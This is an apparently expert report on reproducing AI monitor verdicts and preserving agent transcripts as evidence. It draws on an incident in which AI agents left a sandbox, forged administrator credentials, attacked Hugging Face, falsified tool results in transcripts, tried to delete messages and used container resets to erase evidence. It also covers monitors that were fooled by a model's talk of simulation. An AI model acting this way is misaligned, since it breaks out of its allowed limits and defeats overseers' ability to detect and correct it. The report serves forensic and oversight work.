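Developers who use another company's model as a judge can't hash its weights, so they have to identify it by name. A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version, while an alias, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. If a log contains only an alias, an investigator needs the provider's records to find out which version answered on a given day.

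With a snapshot, the provider promises to keep the model the same, but can still change the server software, the hardware and any safety filters around the model. Outsiders also have to take the provider's word that the model has not changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that unannounced updates by providers make results impossible to reproduce, and they list model-version attestation (proving which version gave an answer) as an unsolved problem.

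An investigator can't always tell from a name which kind it is. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5-20251101 includes a date, but its newer claude-opus-5-5 does not. Investigators should therefore save the provider's documentation from the time, which explains what the name meant.

The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

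Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, showed that this was not proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, though many people took it that way. In the first version of the study, every test number was prime. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The programs failed largely because the June model had started adding formatting marks around its code.

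The criticism is right, but the change would still matter for a monitor. A judge that switched from usually answering "safe" to usually answering "unsafe" would produce very different verdicts even if it had become no better or worse at the task. If new formatting stopped the software from extracting a rating, the monitor could stop raising flags. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions under dated names.

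### How long a model stays available

Outsiders can rerun a snapshot only until the provider retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring most models, three months for specialised variants such as its Codex models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5, which Pombal and colleagues found to be strongly biased towards its own output, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat their test on it through OpenAI's standard service.

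Switching from the dated snapshot to the alias does not help. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after its dated snapshot was shut down and, if so, which model it would point to. OpenAI's list now gives the same shutdown date for both names. If the alias had stayed available, it would have been worse for an investigator, because requests would have kept working but a different model would have answered them.

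Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. An earlier version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, listed a minimum of six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges tested in *Paranoid Monitors*, was retired from Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host, so a retired model may remain available on their services for a time.

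Sixty days is short compared with legal proceedings. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the case could last for years. If a finding may depend on a hosted judge, investigators should finish any repeat runs they are likely to need before the model becomes unavailable. They could also use an open-weight model, which they can download, hash and keep, although it may be a weaker judge.

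Providers also withdraw features needed for a repeat run. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompt objects, which let customers store a prompt with OpenAI and refer to it by an identifier. A log with only the identifier is of little use unless the customer kept a copy of the prompt. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for all models in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. To repeat a verdict that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave at temperature zero, an investigator would need an earlier version of the interface, so the record should also include the interface version.

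A developer can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the company's commitment to preserve the weights of its retired models. Anthropic could therefore rerun an old judge model, but an outsider would need the company's cooperation or a court order. OpenAI tells customers that they may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after it is shut down.

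### Three ways to run a monitor again

Depending on the question, an investigator can apply the same monitor to the same record, a newer monitor to the old record, or an old monitor to a run it never monitored.

Rerunning the same monitor on the same record tests whether the log entry is genuine and whether the verdict is typical of that monitor, but not whether the verdict is right.

Investigators can run a newer monitor on the old record to find out what the agent did. This makes sense when the newer monitor is more accurate, but they have to establish that it is, because newer monitors can have their own blind spots. Anthropic's new offline monitors, for example, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. If the old and new verdicts disagree, someone has to read the transcript to learn which is right.

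Investigators can apply an old monitor to a run it never watched to test whether it would have caught the behaviour if the operator had switched it on. The result helps determine fault, since a company that did not switch on a monitor that would have caught the behaviour is more at fault than one whose monitor would have missed it. The test is only fair if investigators use the version, policy and threshold that existed at the time, and give the monitor only the text it would have received at each step. A monitor that receives the whole run at once, including the break-in, may flag an early step because of what happened later.

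These uses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's claim that its monitoring would have paged staff before the breach is about the system it was running in August, so it does not show what its early July monitors would have caught.

### OpenAI's claim about auto-review

OpenAI released auto-review in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but it was not running in the evaluations. OpenAI's technical report cites preliminary experiments in which auto-review "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one run of a model). Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI wrote only that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, which could be a minority of them.

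#### Which runs and which actions

OpenAI does not say how many rollouts it tested or how it chose them. About 700 agents joined the attack, and testing a handful of the most blatant rollouts would probably produce a better result than testing a random sample. OpenAI also does not say who decided which actions were dangerous. If a language model did, it may have missed the same actions as auto-review, which would make the share of dangerous actions that auto-review caught look higher than it was.

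The result also depends on which actions OpenAI submitted for review. Auto-review assesses only actions that need approval to cross the sandbox boundary. The agents got out through Artifactory, a server OpenAI had deliberately made available to them, and built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them. Codex has network access turned off by default, so requests to Artifactory would normally have needed approval. But a developer whose agents need software packages might well have approved that server in advance, and auto-review would then not have received the requests. In that case, an experiment that submitted every action would overstate what auto-review would have caught.

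#### Which version and threshold

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer in April was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning effort. By late August, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026), the reviewing model was called codex-auto-review, a name without a date. OpenAI's report does not identify the version it tested. If OpenAI used one from August, the experiment shows the verdict a newer monitor gives on the old record, and the words "would have" are misleading.

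Auto-review approves or denies each action, and OpenAI has published no numerical threshold for these decisions. The policy text serves much the same purpose by describing how much risk is acceptable. Businesses can replace part of that text, and individual users can write their own. Anyone rerunning a review would therefore need the exact policy text as well as the model.

#### How often it flags harmless work

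OpenAI published no false positive rate with the claim. The closest figure is from April, when Trębacz and colleagues reported that auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions sent to it in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work. They compared its decisions with requests that users had approved. This suggests a false positive rate of at most about 0.9%, if users were right to approve every request. They probably approved some wrongly, since Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people approve commands without fully understanding them.

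In a synthetic test of agents going beyond what the user wanted, auto-review denied 90.3% of the harmful actions. Dividing that by 0.9% gives a likelihood ratio of about 100, which is good evidence by most standards. But that ratio applies to ordinary coding, whereas agents in ExploitGym had orders to exploit software. If auto-review denied half of the attacks the agents were supposed to carry out, a denial would be at most twice as likely for a dangerous action as for a permitted one.

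There is some reason to worry about this. OpenAI wrote in the same part of its report that its production cyber safeguards would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. Those safeguards are separate from auto-review, but a system that flags the assigned task can't distinguish an agent doing its job from one breaking into Hugging Face. Auto-review may do better because it takes the user's request into account. OpenAI says it can approve even high-risk actions when the user has given enough authorisation.

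OpenAI could find out fairly easily how often auto-review denies legitimate hacking. According to METR, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. OpenAI could run auto-review on a few hundred of the others, though someone would first have to remove the agents that had cheated in other ways.

It also matters whether a claim counts runs or individual actions. If auto-review has an independent 0.9% chance of denying each harmless action, a run with 500 harmless actions has about a 99% chance of at least one denial. For runs that long, a claim that it flagged every attacking agent at least once would therefore be very weak evidence that it can detect attacks. OpenAI's claim that it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run is much stronger evidence, provided the false positive rate was low.

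#### What a replay cannot show

In live use, a denial changes what happens next because Codex receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after a denial more than half the time. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's turn.

In a recorded run, each action follows from earlier ones that nobody blocked, so the recording is no guide to what would have happened after the first denial. Knowing when that denial would have come is more useful than knowing how many dangerous actions auto-review would have flagged in total. An early interruption might have prevented the whole attack. But a very persistent agent might have looked for a route that needed no approval, a weakness that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge.

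To find out, researchers would have to run the agents again with auto-review switched on, but OpenAI stopped all use of the main model, an unreleased research model, on 25 July. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model. The weights still exist in restricted storage, so OpenAI could in principle allow a controlled test later. GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

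The same problem affects another of OpenAI's results. After the incident, the company found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. The report does not name the model, and if it was not the research model, the reduction may not apply to the agents that did most of the damage.

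METR did not check any of these claims, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. However, METR wrote in its report that the production cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on.

Auto-review probably would have flagged many of the attackers' actions. OpenAI designed it to block agents that search for credentials or send secrets to untrusted destinations, and the attackers did both, often openly. But the published evidence does not show that it would have stopped the attack, or that OpenAI could have used it in ExploitGym without blocking the test itself.

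### OpenAI's charts of misbehaviour during training

OpenAI made its charts of misbehaviour by tuning a newer monitor with hindsight and then running it over old transcripts. Some of the charts show communication between agents, and one shows agents probing out-of-bounds infrastructure more and more often during part of a training run.

If the monitor catches the same share of cases throughout training, a chart of its verdicts will show the right trend, even if the rates are wrong. But OpenAI tuned the monitor on what the finished model did in July. Earlier versions of the model may have misbehaved in ways that look different, and the monitor could miss more of those cases. Suppose 2% of runs contain the behaviour throughout training, and the monitor catches 40% of cases early on and 80% later. The chart would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, even though the behaviour had not become more common.

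The communication charts allow a partial check on this, because they show serious cases rising while the overall rate stayed roughly level. If the monitor had only become better at recognising communication in later transcripts, the overall rate would probably have risen too. That makes the rise in serious cases more believable, unless the monitor was also more inclined to rate later messages as serious. The chart of infrastructure probing has no comparable check.

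OpenAI could test both explanations by having people label random samples from early, middle and late in training, without telling them which stage each sample came from. It could also run the monitor as it stood before the incident over the same transcripts. The gap between the old and new monitors' results would show how much hindsight had added, and the old monitor's results would show what OpenAI could have noticed at the time. The published charts don't show this, so they are poor evidence that the company ignored a visible trend.

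Each chart also covers a single training run, and the one for infrastructure probing covers only part of its run. OpenAI does not explain why it chose those runs or that period. Outsiders would need access to the training transcripts to check those choices. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run their own prompt-based classifiers over training data, partly to find out how often similar incidents occurred.

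## Keeping the records complete and unaltered

Rerunning a monitor on an old transcript is useful only if the transcript is unchanged and nothing important is missing from it. Neither was certain in the Hugging Face incident. Agents gained administrator control of a server that held much of the evidence, tried to delete messages on it, and put false results into some of their own transcripts.

### Custody from capture to report

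A record's chain of custody is the documented history of who held it, when, and what they did to it. For a monitor's verdict, the chain should start when software writes the transcript, because the agent and the company's staff may have had chances to change the transcript by the time an investigator asks for a copy.

The best protection is to send each entry straight to storage that the monitored system can't reach. The logging software gets a credential that lets it add entries but not read, change or delete them. The storage service can also block all deletions for a fixed period, even by administrators. The service should run under a separate account, because an intruder who takes over the research environment would otherwise control the log too.

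The agents' message board had no such protection. METR worked from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July. By then, agents had held administrator access to the underlying cluster for about a day and could have rewritten the board. METR considers a material change unlikely because its sweep found no successful edits or deletions, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

Staff can alter records too, and a company under investigation may have a reason to. An access log, which lists everyone who opened, exported or changed a file, helps rule this out. The log needs the same separate storage as the records.

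ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline on digital evidence published in 2012, covers the next steps: identifying the evidence, collecting or copying it, and preserving it. It asks investigators to document their work well enough for another expert to assess it. At a minimum, the custody record should contain:

- a unique identifier for each item;
- who accessed it, when and where;
- who checked it out of storage, and why;
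- any unavoidable change, with the name of the person responsible and the reason.

The guideline was written for computers and phones, but it also works for an export of transcripts. The record would list the person who ran the export, the search they used, the number of files it returned and a digital fingerprint of each file. METR reports the search that produced its final set of transcripts, which many investigations would not do, but it relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted.

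Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping an attack, because responders want to wipe compromised machines quickly. When OpenAI replaced the compromised Artifactory server in early July, it preserved the old server's storage. The replacement started empty, so the old messages disappeared from the running service, but a copy should still exist in the preserved storage. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster. In its account of that response, OpenAI does not mention copying the disks first.

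### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same value. If a copy has the same hash as the original, the two are identical, which is why Rule 902(14) accepts hashes for certifying copies.

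A hash kept beside the file offers little protection, because whoever changes the file can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder. Software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so altering, inserting or removing an entry changes every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute all the hashes or cut off the most recent entries. The operator can expose such tampering by regularly depositing the latest hash with someone outside the company.

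Proving that an entry belongs to a long chain takes a hash for every later entry, which could mean millions. A Merkle tree needs far fewer because it combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains.

Here is an invented example with four entries from a monitor's log. The hashes have only two digits to keep the sums short.

| Entry | Content | Hash |
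|---|---|---|
| A | 14:01, run 48211, rated 1 | 14 |
| B | 14:02, run 48212, rated 1 | 52 |
| C | 14:03, run 48213, rated 4, flagged | 38 |
| D | 14:04, run 48214, rated 2 | 71 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits:

- A and B: 3 × 14 + 7 × 52 = 406, which gives 06.
- C and D: 3 × 38 + 7 × 71 = 611, which gives 11.
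- Root: 3 × 6 + 7 × 11 = 95.

The operator deposits the root, 95, with an outside party. Suppose someone later hides the flag by changing C's rating from 4 to 2. That changes C's hash to 39, the combined hash of C and D to 14, and the root to 16. Anyone who compares the new root with the deposited 95 knows that something in the log has changed.

The operator can also prove that C was in the log without revealing the other entries, which may contain other people's data. The operator hands over C, the hash of D (71) and the combined hash of A and B (06). A court computes C's hash, repeats the last two sums and gets 95. In a tree of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

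Short, predictable entries like these need a random value added before hashing. Otherwise someone could work out what D contains by hashing likely entries until one gave 71.

A matching root proves that nobody has changed the entries since the operator deposited the root, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that the software recorded everything. If the monitor never received run 48215, the root will still match even though the tree has no entry for that run.

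### Trusted timestamps and signing keys

A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The operator sends a hash of the record, rather than the record itself, to a time-stamping authority. This outside service adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.

Timestamping prevents backdating, so nobody could write an alert in August and pass it off as one from June. But a timestamp gives only the latest time the record could have been written, since an operator can timestamp an old file at any time. The method works best when software requests a timestamp for every entry as it arrives.

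Timestamps would be especially useful for proving notice. If OpenAI's security tool had timestamped the 27 June port-sweep alert when it fired, outsiders could check the alert's time to within seconds without relying on the company.

Signatures can be trusted only if the signing key is secure. According to OpenAI, on 13 July agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials and used it to forge their own. An intruder who obtained a logging service's key could likewise sign false entries that would pass every signature check. Such a key belongs on separate hardware that signs on request and never releases it.

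### A recent implementation

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) combines several of these methods for agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, including those run by different organisations. Its software turns selected events into structured records and works out the links between them, such as which request produced which file. It then hashes the records and links into a Merkle tree. A signed receipt covers the tree's root and a separate hash of the whole bundle.

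An investigator can check the bundle without access to the original systems. The verifier first tests the signature and hashes, and rejects the bundle if any fail. Otherwise, it applies rules for six kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as an agent fetching a web address that policy forbids.

The researchers tested it on 240 runs in which a small language model chose the agent's actions. Of these, 120 contained one of the six behaviours and the other 120 were matched harmless runs. The verifier found all 120 suspicious cases, identified the right record each time and flagged none of the harmless runs. All 240 receipts passed. Checking one bundle took a median of 1.6 milliseconds, and a bundle with 1,000 hashes took about 31 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave records unsealed.

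The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The model chose the same action in all 20 runs of each kind, so the test amounts to twelve scenarios repeated twenty times. Alshammari and colleagues also wrote both the rules and the scenarios. More importantly for custody, they did not systematically alter sealed bundles to test whether the verifier would detect the changes. It probably would, because the hash and signature methods are well established, but it could still miss a change because of a software bug.

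A valid receipt does not show that the records match what happened or that the capture was complete. Someone could also substitute an older valid bundle for the right one, unless investigators have an independent record of the expected root. The study did not cover legal custody or trusted timestamps.

### Transcripts that agents falsified

Hashing a record makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't reveal whether the record was already false. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word appears to have printed a different one, and the agent's reasoning shows that it was testing whether the falsification worked. A hash computed moments later would still have matched the transcript, because the output had been falsified before the hash was computed.

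All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR cannot rule out subtler cases, which would by design be harder to detect. But if agents had progressed to falsifying results on a large scale, METR would have expected to find some cases of intermediate severity, and it found none. That argument is reasonable, so falsified results are unlikely to have changed the main account of the attack.

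The agents' chains of thought were more reliable on this point than the tool results. METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were falsifying. The steps they took to prepare a falsified result also stayed visible in the transcript. An investigator who doubts a tool result can therefore read the reasoning and actions before it, then compare the result with network or server logs that the agent could not edit.

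The names on the message board were also unreliable, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by the end of that day. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which agent had first claimed the name. METR established authorship more reliably by finding the transcript action that posted each message.

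#### Two statements that seem to conflict

METR wrote that agents had used their technique to "alter outputs in our actual transcripts". In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". If graders and monitors read the same transcripts that METR received, the two statements can't both be literally true.

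They may have read something else. OpenAI may keep another log, recorded outside the agent's reach, that contains the true results. But METR guessed that a model checking for cheating would have used a transcript like the ones METR had.

OpenAI may also have meant only that no agent edited a stored log. METR's findings support that narrower claim, since it found no successful changes to earlier entries up to 13 July. On this reading, OpenAI's sentence would be correct but misleading, because the log accurately recorded a false result and a monitor reading the log would still receive it.

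The sentence could also be true because there was little to affect. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to check how agents had obtained their answers, and no chain-of-thought monitor was running, so falsified results could not have misled either one.

It is harder to believe that OpenAI had not observed the cases METR described, because METR submitted a draft covering them on 19 August, a week before both reports appeared. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it had no chance to question the sentence.

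OpenAI most likely meant edits to stored logs. The company could settle the question by naming the log and comparing it with METR's 96 transcripts. If the log contains the true results, OpenAI's monitors had a more accurate record than METR did. If it contains the false results, any retrospective verdict based on those entries should be rechecked.

### Testing whether transcripts are missing

A set of genuine transcripts can still omit most of what happened. METR checked for gaps by comparing the transcripts with the message board, a second record of the same events. It took a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

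Of the 100 messages, the agent traced 93 to the exact action. For six more, it found the agent probably responsible but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. (The rows of METR's detailed breakdown add up to 101, so METR apparently counted one message twice.) The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%, which fits METR's estimate that METR had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

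METR also concludes that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone does not quite establish this, because 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of 94.6%.

Several of the gaps had identifiable causes. Some transcripts stopped early, including one whose agent apparently posted a message two hours after its last recorded action. Other gaps appeared when a container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, reset to an earlier state and erased the agent's recent history from both its transcript and its memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of activity after agents joined the board.

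Some agents hoped to use resets to erase evidence. METR found no sign that they succeeded, but a successful reset would have erased some of the evidence that it had happened.

The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because METR's final set consisted mostly of transcripts that mentioned that board and the sample came from it too. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. METR's understanding was consistent with that estimate, though METR did not investigate it carefully.

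#### What the first selection left out

Most of the roughly 285 transcripts METR had by its second visit came from an OpenAI search for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Of 100 messages METR sampled from the board, 15 concerned Hugging Face. METR could trace only three of those to an author in its set, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six.

Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%. By that estimate, about 70% of the relevant activity came from agents whose transcripts the investigators did not have.

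The investigators found the falsified tool results only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the larger dataset. METR had asked for broader data on 3 August and offered to proceed without it, provided that METR's report described the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would take substantial extra time, but decided to supply the data after repeating the test.

The episode shows why it matters how investigators select transcripts. Searches for known steps tend to find agents that did what investigators already expected. The later search for any transcript that mentioned the board was simpler to explain and much harder to skew.

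### Reconstructing missing times

The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no timestamp for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, investigators could not reliably tell which agent had acted first.

METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that printed the date. It spread the actions between two known times evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with nine actions in between, METR would place them two minutes apart.

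To measure the error, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds. 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the largest error was about nine hours.

This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden ones were usually close to others that were still visible. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript are less reliable. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. The times METR had read from tool results were accurate to within seconds, and its estimates for actions in between were accurate to within a few minutes.

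Some of METR's times are also close to those in OpenAI's published timeline. METR puts the first successful reading of files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. METR puts the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's machines at around 16:00, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. METR used OpenAI's timeline for some technical details, so these matches may not be fully independent.

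The times are accurate enough to order events that happened hours apart, but not always to show who did something first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified results shortly before the agent that made the technique popular, and it acknowledges that inaccurate times could explain this. The known times also came from tool results, the same kind of record that some agents falsified. METR discarded times that were out of order in the transcript or fell outside its start and end, which should have caught large errors.

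### Confirmation from Hugging Face

The strongest check on one organisation's records is another organisation's records of the same events. Matching credentials and a matching server name first linked the two investigations. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had also found the account on an outside service where the agents had stored stolen data and tools.

The two companies' records also match on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July. In the transcripts METR read, agents discovered the same day that their stolen credentials had stopped working, and one posted the news to the board.

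Hugging Face's logs were not entirely safe from tampering, because agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. But the agents would have had to make consistent changes at two companies to produce a false match, and nothing suggests that they tried. The matches support the conclusion that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. They are much weaker evidence for the figure of 700 agents or for any account of the agents' reasoning, because those depend on transcripts that only OpenAI held.

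### Which evidence disappears first

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. They carried out actions one at a time on a test computer and compared copies of the disk made before and after each action. Some of the most useful evidence disappeared within a day or never reached the disk.

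| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model (OpenClaw) | Never stored |
| List of subagents the agent started (OpenClaw) | Deleted on completion or, by default, after about an hour |
| Runtime log (OpenClaw) | 24 hours |
| Customers' inputs and outputs (Anthropic, 2025) | 30 days by default |
| Inputs and outputs that broke usage policies (Anthropic, 2025) | Up to two years |
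| Conversation transcript (OpenClaw) | Stays on disk; deleting a session only renames the file |

The 24-hour limit also makes tampering harder to detect. OpenClaw records each tool call in both its runtime log and its transcript. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a call that appears only in the log may mean that someone altered the transcript. After a day, the log is gone and nobody can compare the two. OpenClaw also deletes old logs when it starts up, so an investigator who restarts the assistant to look around could destroy them. Copying the disk first is much safer.

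The exact text sent to the model is harder to recover because OpenClaw assembles it from instructions, memory files and the conversation, any of which may change later. Investigators can partly rebuild the old versions from edits the agent made through its own tools, but not from edits the user made directly.

### Privacy limits and retention duties

Keeping every record forever is unrealistic because transcripts contain personal messages, passwords and business secrets, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts.

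Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, which have been cited as a model, the company kept detected violations for longer than other transcripts, so its monitors' verdicts partly determined which transcripts survived. After 30 days, most of the unflagged transcripts would be gone, so nobody could sample them to find out what the monitors had missed. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged transcripts, with personal details removed, would solve much of this problem.

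OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no inputs or outputs by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under such contracts, and suggest restricting who qualifies. The customer may still have its own copy. If the contract allowed the provider to keep a hash of each exchange, the provider could later confirm that the customer's copy was genuine without storing the text.

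A 30-day retention limit would have been too short for the Hugging Face investigation. Records of the agents' activity from 8 to 13 July would have expired by 12 August, and METR received its near-complete set on 15 August. Companies normally suspend deletion once they expect a lawsuit or receive a preservation demand, such as the one 15 attorneys general sent to OpenAI. They have to do this early because suspending deletion doesn't recover records that are already gone.

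The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum retention period for logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

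They would probably not have helped in this case anyway, because testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The Act's research exemption might also cover it.

Six months can also be too short a time to keep transcripts. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August. A company that deleted its transcripts as soon as a six-month minimum had passed would no longer have had the transcripts of the break-in by then.

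## Turning verdicts into a finding others can challenge

If investigators still have the transcript, the monitor's error rates can seem irrelevant, because the transcript is the evidence and the verdict only helps people find the relevant passage. A careful investigator would read the flagged passage, cite it and leave the verdict out of the finding.

This is right for a single act in a transcript that people can read, and investigators should write most findings that way. It doesn't work when there is too much to read. Nobody could read all the transcripts to check the claim that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. That number depends on an LLM judge's verdicts, even though people checked some of the passages.

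It also doesn't work when the developer has deleted the transcript or won't release it. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. In July, Anthropic promised to release one transcript, from the attack through PyPI, but it withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected. Readers of both reports have to rely on someone else's reading of most of the material, and language models did much of that reading.

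If what the operator knew is in dispute, the finding has to cite the alert staff received rather than the transcript, which they may never have opened.

### From flag to finding

Before anyone interprets a flag, someone should save the verdict, the text the monitor received and the whole transcript. Investigators should also record the run number and step of every passage they copy. METR lost track of which agent had produced one piece of reasoning it quoted. It had seen many similar passages but hadn't collected them before leaving OpenAI's premises, so nobody can trace the quote to its source.

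The investigator then reads the flagged passage, with enough of the surrounding steps to follow it, and describes what the agent did without reusing the monitor's wording. For example, the investigator might write "downloaded 14 files", which another person can check, instead of "exfiltrated data", which already contains a judgement about whether the agent was allowed to have the files.

A second person should read the same passage without knowing the monitor's rating or the first reader's conclusion, and the report should disclose any disagreement. Running the same model again is a poor substitute. METR's second reader of the malicious pull request was another analysis agent, which knew the first agent's conclusion and judged the pull request even more leniently.

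Both readers should see the agent's actions before its reasoning. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI attack. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Leaving the reasoning out completely would also be a mistake. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's break-in only because that model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning, and the monitor flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed.

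Next, investigators look for a record that the agent could not easily have changed, such as Hugging Face's logs in OpenAI's case. In the PyPI attack, the package registry and the 15 outside systems that installed the package should have their own records.

Investigators also have to test other explanations. Someone may have authorised the act, another agent may have used the same name, or a script the agent started may have acted much later. METR traced one message to a background script that was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Its classifier also flagged a case of tampering from before the message board existed. METR now thinks the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or the act was not tampering.

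Sometimes investigators can test an explanation without settling it. One agent warned others to stop an experiment on their own tool calls because the agents that volunteered had gone silent, which suggested that the volunteers had crashed their own runs. METR did not have a chance to confirm this for each agent, so it counted the agents that had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. There were seven, while the highest count for any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours was four. This makes the explanation more likely but does not prove it, and METR presented it that way.

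The finding should state how confident the investigators are and why, and which standard of proof they used. "High confidence" is of little use to a reader without the reasons. METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets and used angle brackets for words whose meaning it was unsure of. It left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision.

### Combining verdicts

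Investigators often have several verdicts on one run. Multiplying the verdicts' likelihood ratios is correct only if the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make another judge more likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose two judges each flag 80% of attacks and 4% of harmless runs, so that a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 20. If their errors are independent, both will flag 64% of attacks and 0.16% of harmless runs, and two flags together have a ratio of 400. If the second judge always agrees with the first, both will flag 80% of attacks and 4% of harmless runs, and the ratio is still 20.

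Most pairs of judges probably fall in between. Suppose that, of the runs the first judge flagged, the second also flags 90% of the attacks and half of the harmless ones. The second flag then has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the two flags together have a ratio of 20 × 1.8 = 36.

| Judges' errors | Both flag an attack | Both flag a harmless run | Combined ratio | Chance of an attack, if 1 run in 1,000 contains one |
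|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 0.16% | 400 | 29% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 2% | 36 | 3.5% |
| Always the same | 80% | 4% | 20 | 2% |

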